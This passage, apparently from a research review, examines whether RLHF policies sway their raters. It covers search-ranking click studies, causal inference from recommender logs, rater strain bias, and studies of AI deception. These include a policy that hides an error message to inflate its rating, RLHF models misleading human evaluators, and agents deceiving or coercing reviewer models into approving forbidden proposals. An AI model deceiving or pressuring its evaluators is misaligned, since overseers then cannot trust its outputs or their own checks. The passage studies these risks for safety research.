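- a myopic policy with a larger reward model trained on all past comparisons
- a myopic policy that can consult the raters about every candidate answer, as a control for extra information
- a foresighted policy that uses the labels the swayed raters actually give
- a policy rewarded over several rounds of retraining, as in M-FOS

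The habit should lower an answer's score under the initial reward model. Otherwise the myopic and foresighted policies might both adopt it, and the researchers could not tell them apart. With raters who can't be swayed, the foresighted policy should do at least as well as the myopic ones. The researchers would then make the raters easier to sway until the foresighted policy did worse.

Developers could find out which side of that point real raters are on by comparing two panels of people. One would grade answers throughout training, and the other would see answers only at the end. If the panels disagreed about the habit by more than the simulated raters did at the reversal point, developers should keep the policy myopic. If the panels disagreed by much less, the foresighted correction would be worth using.

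## How far people and model judges are moved in practice

Whether a policy should stay myopic depends partly on how easily it can sway its raters. Simulations can't settle this, because researchers decide how susceptible their simulated raters are. Studies of real people and working model judges give better evidence, but they variously measure changes in behavior, belief and preference. A viewer might click on a video only because it is at the top of the page. She might also come to believe a false claim in the video, or develop a taste for videos like it. The click may have no further consequences, whereas a new belief or preference can affect how she judges the next video.

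A rater's approval is also behaviour, so it can rise without any change in what she believes or prefers. She may approve more answers because she is in a hurry.

### Clicks on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) is a careful field study of how the order of search results affects what people click. The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results before they appeared on the screen. For each new search, it chose an arrangement at random, such as the normal order or one with the first two results swapped. It ran in 85 people's browsers between September 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

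People clicked Google's first result 43% of the time when it was in its usual place and 24% of the time when it was moved down one place. When it was moved down two places, its click rate fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of more than half its clicks. The effect was larger on the small share of searches that normally included a shopping box, where the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and shown with ads and boxes, compared with a page that had neither.

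These figures set a lower bound on Google's performative power, the largest average change that its available actions can cause. For clicks on the first result, the bound is about 0.27 per search. Hardt and colleagues earlier derived a bound from an observational study of search advertising, in which an ad in the first slot received 0.0048 more clicks per view than one in the second. That is a 21% increase, but it is small in absolute terms because people rarely click on ads in either slot.

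The researchers recruited people they trusted, in person or by email, so the participants were not a random sample. However, the European Commission, which fined Google in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the UK.

In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the first search result received the most clicks on average. Training a ranking system on raw clicks would therefore reinforce almost any order it had already chosen, much as a reward model can learn to favour whatever its policy tends to write. The clicks did contain some information about quality, because Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did there. But the system would need data in which the order varied for reasons unrelated to quality to separate the effect of quality from that of position.

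### Why a short experiment can miss slow drift

The researchers assumed that the arrangement of one search does not affect how a person behaves in later ones. This let them randomise individual searches instead of people, but it also meant the experiment could not detect a lasting change. The extension could show the same person any of the arrangements, so a new habit would affect her clicks under all of them and largely cancel out of the comparison.

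To detect slow drift, researchers have to assign people to different systems for a long time and then offer everyone the same choices. Suppose a video feed raises the chance that someone picks a political video from a standard menu by 0.2 percentage points a week, starting from 20%. After two weeks, the groups differ by 0.4 points. If each person makes one choice, detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 81,000 people per group. After a year, the difference is 10.4 points, and about 140 people per group are enough. A null result from a few thousand people over two weeks would be compatible with either a large eventual change or no change at all.

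In long experiments, people who dislike the altered service may leave, and those who remain may be unusually tolerant of it or easy to influence. Such experiments can also be hard to keep running. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a Bing experiment that was part of the Commission's investigation had to stop after one week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality.

Search is also a poor guide to social-media feeds and video recommendations. People who search usually know what they want, while a feed shows them things they did not ask for, over many sessions. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a foresighted recommender changed users' preferences a lot. Click rates from single searches can't confirm or contradict that result, because they don't measure how preferences change over many sessions.

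### Selection that looks like influence

Platforms' logs can cover years, so they are an obvious place to look for drift, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose people who watch cryptocurrency videos get more of them recommended and later watch even more. The recommendations may have increased their interest, or the platform may have detected an interest that was already growing. The usual remedy is to compare people who had the same history but received different recommendations. This is impossible if the recommender follows fixed rules, because people with the same history then receive the same recommendations.

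Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, work out when logs can still provide an answer. They call the effect of a platform's actions on what people consume the *steerability of consumption*. Let $x_t$ be what a person watches in week $t$ and $u_t$ what the platform recommends. Their model is

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

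The function $f$ represents habit, and $\xi_t$ represents outside events such as news. An auditor wants to know $g$, the effect of recommendations on viewing. The platform reacts to current viewing through $h$ and carries over some of its previous recommendations through $r$.

Cheng and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate the effect of recommendations from logs if random shocks change viewing in two consecutive weeks and the platform responds to them strongly enough. Suppose a platform recommends one cryptocurrency video for each hour a person watched this week, plus half the number it recommended last week. Last week, a news story caught Asha's attention but not Ben's, so the platform recommended four videos to her and none to him. This week, another event leads both to watch for three hours, but the platform recommends five videos to Asha and three to Ben. If people in Asha's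 position then watch an hour more than people in Ben's, each extra recommendation adds half an hour of viewing.

The first shock makes the recommendations differ, and the second lets people with different recommendations have the same current viewing. With fewer than two shocks, there are starting conditions under which the auditor can't determine the effect from a single week's history, however many people the logs cover. One shock can be enough if the relationships are linear and the auditor has a longer history for each person.

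The method also assumes that Asha's earlier recommendations affect her future viewing only through what she watches this week and what the platform recommends now. If they also changed her tastes in a way that her three hours of viewing don't reveal, the auditor will wrongly attribute that change to the latest recommendations. An auditor can include long-term habits in $x_t$, but only those she knows how to measure. The method is therefore weakest for gradual changes in taste, which short experiments also tend to miss.

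Adjusting for a longer history reduces this problem but leaves fewer people to compare. Cheng and colleagues showed this trade-off in avocado sales data, treating price as the action and demand as the response. When they adjusted for one earlier period of demand, they could make every comparison they needed. When they adjusted for nine, they had no comparable cases for 26% of the data at high prices and 20% at low prices. They also used synthetic data but no recommender logs, so their work provides a method but does not estimate how far any recommender steers its users.

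In RLHF, policies usually sample their answers at random, so two similar raters may read different answers to the same prompt. Developers who log what each rater has read could use these random differences to estimate how much the answers influence raters.

### When a rater overrates an output

Research on raters has concentrated on what they believe about particular outputs. A rater's belief is *inflated* if she overrates a policy's outputs by more than she would overrate those of a policy that did not seek her approval. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define this formally for raters who see only part of what a system does. Let $G$ be the true worth of the system's work and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the worth that the rater infers from what she sees. Her overestimate is

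$$E^+ = \max(0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if both the rater's overestimate, $E^+$, and the apparent value of the work, $G_{\text{obs}}$, are higher on average. For example, if the reference policy installs some software imperfectly, the result might be worth 6 but look worth 7, an overestimate of 1. Another policy hides an error message, so its work is worth 4 but looks worth 9. This is deceptive inflation, because the overestimate rises to 5 and the apparent value rises to 9. A third policy's work is worth 9 and looks worth 9. It also looks better than the reference policy's work, but it isn't deceptive inflation because the rater doesn't overestimate it.

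Lang and colleagues use the truly best policy as their reference. They prove that when the true state fully determines what the rater sees, and the policy that looks best is not truly best, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, sacrifice true value to stop the rater underestimating it, or both.

Auditors rarely have an optimal policy to compare with. Emmons, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the team had considered a definition that would accept any reference policy, but feared that a badly chosen one would change the definition's meaning too much. An auditor could still use the policy from before RLHF as the reference, as long as she reports that choice and does not rely on the theorem. Emmons also explained that the definition deliberately does not depend on what information the policy has about the rater. A policy that has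 learned by trial and error to hide mistakes meets the definition, even if it has no representation of why hiding them works.

In this paper's model, the rater forms beliefs in a fixed way, so an inflated belief does not change how she would judge the next output. Her mistaken labels can still change a reward model that trains on them, and the policy would then be steering the reward model by misleading her.

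### Testing whether RLHF misleads people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each task and compared how evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They did not tell evaluators which model had written an output, and nobody judged the same question twice.

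| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

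The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. People approved more outputs even though the models' true accuracy barely improved. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the effect did not come from a gullible few. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, which suggests they were not trying less hard.

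*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) greatly weakened what had looked like strong evidence that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The original paper's training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models did not see the stories at all, so they could not check answers against them. Since the policy also usually could not learn to give the right answer, training could reward little except answers that sounded right.

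Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for story questions with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. Even then, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so something about the older model or the other changes must have contributed to it.

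The researchers did not repeat the human evaluations on the corrected policy, so nobody knows whether its remaining mistakes are more convincing than those of an untrained one. Even if they are, raters could approve fewer wrong answers overall. Suppose people accepted 70% of the corrected policy's wrong answers, as they did for the original trained policy. Since 28% of the corrected policy's answers are wrong, about 20% of all its answers would be wrong but accepted, compared with roughly 35% for the original trained policy and 22% before training. A reward model learns from all the labels, so the number of mistakes affects it as well as how convincing each one is.

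The other settings remain unresolved. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had cut off about a third of its prompts. The code had also limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. That defence is partly convincing for tasks that raters really can't check. The original human data suggest that people accept more wrong answers when training rewards plausibility and neither the policy nor the reward model has access to the truth, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens when both have the information they need.

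Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that it has caused problems in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. They dispute how much of that incentive appears in ordinary training on paid annotators' labels.

### Beliefs about what a model can do

A rater's beliefs about the model itself could also affect many later judgements. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. For instance, a rater who expects the trained agent to make mistakes on a short route may sensibly prefer a longer one that is easier to follow. The paper uses a similar example to show that the better label can depend on what the agent will be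 able to do after training.

This gives a policy a possible way to influence future labels without changing anyone's values. A run of competent-looking answers could convince a rater that the policy is reliable, and she might then give it the benefit of the doubt on an answer she can't check. The study shows that beliefs about ability can change and that they affect preferences, but the researchers changed those beliefs on purpose. It doesn't show whether a policy's ordinary answers change them enough to alter later labels.

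### Raters' working conditions as a rival explanation

Labels can also drift for reasons unrelated to the policy. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long exposure to distressing material or stressful conditions may change what raters prefer. For example, a rater who has spent weeks reading about violence might start to favour answers that offer immediate reassurance. Developers who saw only the shift in labels could mistake it for the policy's influence.

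Their model of the effect is simple. Suppose that without strain, raters would prefer one answer to another with probability $p_0$. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises that probability by $\delta$, the average becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $p_0 = 0.5$, $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, the preference rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the new figure exactly would widen the score gap between the two answers by 0.12. Optimisation can magnify this effect. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the odds of producing the favoured answer rise about 3.3-fold if the policy reaches its theoretical optimum.

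Collecting more labels does not remove the bias, because the strained raters err in the same direction. For the same reason, high agreement among raters is weak evidence that their labels are unbiased. If raters share an employer and similar conditions, their labels may also be correlated, which makes the bias harder to estimate. For clusters of $n$ raters with a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent raters is the total divided by $1 + (n-1)\rho$. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 gives about as much information as 48 independent raters.

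All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no data from preference raters. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They predict that raters' preference for reassuring answers will grow with exposure, which only companies with records of individual raters can check. Outsiders can test their other prediction, that the effect on trained models will be strongest for prompts about distress or loneliness and weak for neutral questions. But a policy that had learned to reassure people mainly in distressing conversations could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone wouldn't identify the cause.

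Working conditions also complicate tests for steering. Comparing raters who graded answers throughout training with people who saw them only at the end would not separate the policy's influence from the effects of long work. A better comparison group would spend just as long, under the same conditions, grading a reference policy's answers to the same prompts. Suppose both groups initially choose the more reassuring of two fixed answers 50% of the time. After a month, raters of the tested policy choose it 58% of the time and raters of the reference policy 55%. Shared conditions could then account for 5 points of the rise, and the difference between the policies for the other 3. Part of those 3 points might still come from strain, if the tested policy's answers were more upsetting to read.

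### How far one model moves another

Model judges are easier to study than people because researchers can start each test with an identical copy of the judge. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI agents can change one another's decisions. They told one agent to influence another by persuasion, deception or coercion, then compared the outcome with runs without that instruction.

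The measure closest to steering comes from a simulated research project. Two agents work on the same problem and share a forum, and one agent, the influencer, has a hidden instruction to redirect the research of the other, the target. Afterwards a third model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the target's whole session and the forum and gives a *drift score* from 0 to 1 for how far the target's final direction has shifted towards the one the influencer wanted. A score of at least 0.5 counts as a pivot.

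A high score doesn't prove influence, because two researchers working on the same problem may independently arrive at the same idea. Influence is therefore measured as the difference in pivot rates between runs with and without the hidden instruction. The instruction raised the rate by an average of 21.36 percentage points across all pairs of models. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of 23 pairs and exceeded 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence another copy of itself. Because a pivot is counted only when the score crosses a cut-off, the measure includes a shift from 0.49 to 0.51 but misses a larger one from 0.1 to 0.4.

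Three other environments resemble an overseer's work more closely. A reviewing agent checks a proposal against written rules on data protection, code security or research methods, and each proposal contains grounds for rejection. The table gives the average change in approval, in percentage points.

| Instruction to the proposing agent | All runs | Runs in which it followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
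| Persuade | +18.9 | +17.7 |
| Deceive | +31.2 | +35.5 |
| Coerce | +5.7 | +15.0 |

These categories reflect the agents' instructions more closely than their behavior. The persuasion instruction forbade making things up, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of runs without an instruction to influence. The second column excludes the persuasion runs with false claims, and persuasion still had a similar effect.

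A larger concern is that the reviewer had more chances to approve when the other agent was trying to influence it. Runs without an instruction to influence the reviewer ended at its first decision, while the others could continue after a rejection, with up to four messages from each side. If a reviewer approved at random 10% of the time, four independent decisions would produce at least one approval in 34% of runs, a rise of 24 points without any influence. Real reviewers probably tend to repeat an earlier rejection, so the actual effect is likely to be smaller. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include this effect. A control agent that could resubmit its proposal without arguing for it would make the effect measurable.

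The results are good evidence that current model judges can be persuaded to approve things their rules forbid. They do not show how often a model would try to persuade a judge without being instructed to. A judge's approval and stated reasons also may not reveal whether its view of the proposal has changed.

### Whether the change lasts

None of these experiments measured whether a policy's outputs changed how an evaluator judged later work. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that one search does not affect the next. Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements of two models' outputs, but did not have the same people judge a common set of answers before and after reading those outputs. In the oversight tests by Smith and colleagues, a run ended once the reviewer approved a proposal, so the reviewer never went on to assess one from someone else.

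The experiments show that position can change what people click on, and that another agent's messages can change a model's verdict. How much of this influence a rater or a model judge carries over to the next piece of work, and for how long, has not been measured. The 2025 study of raters' beliefs comes closest to measuring it for people, because a belief about an agent's abilities could carry over from one judgement to the next. In the simulated research project, the target's work changed direction over a session of up to 16 turns, but the drift score measures what the target chose to study, not how it evaluated anyone's work.
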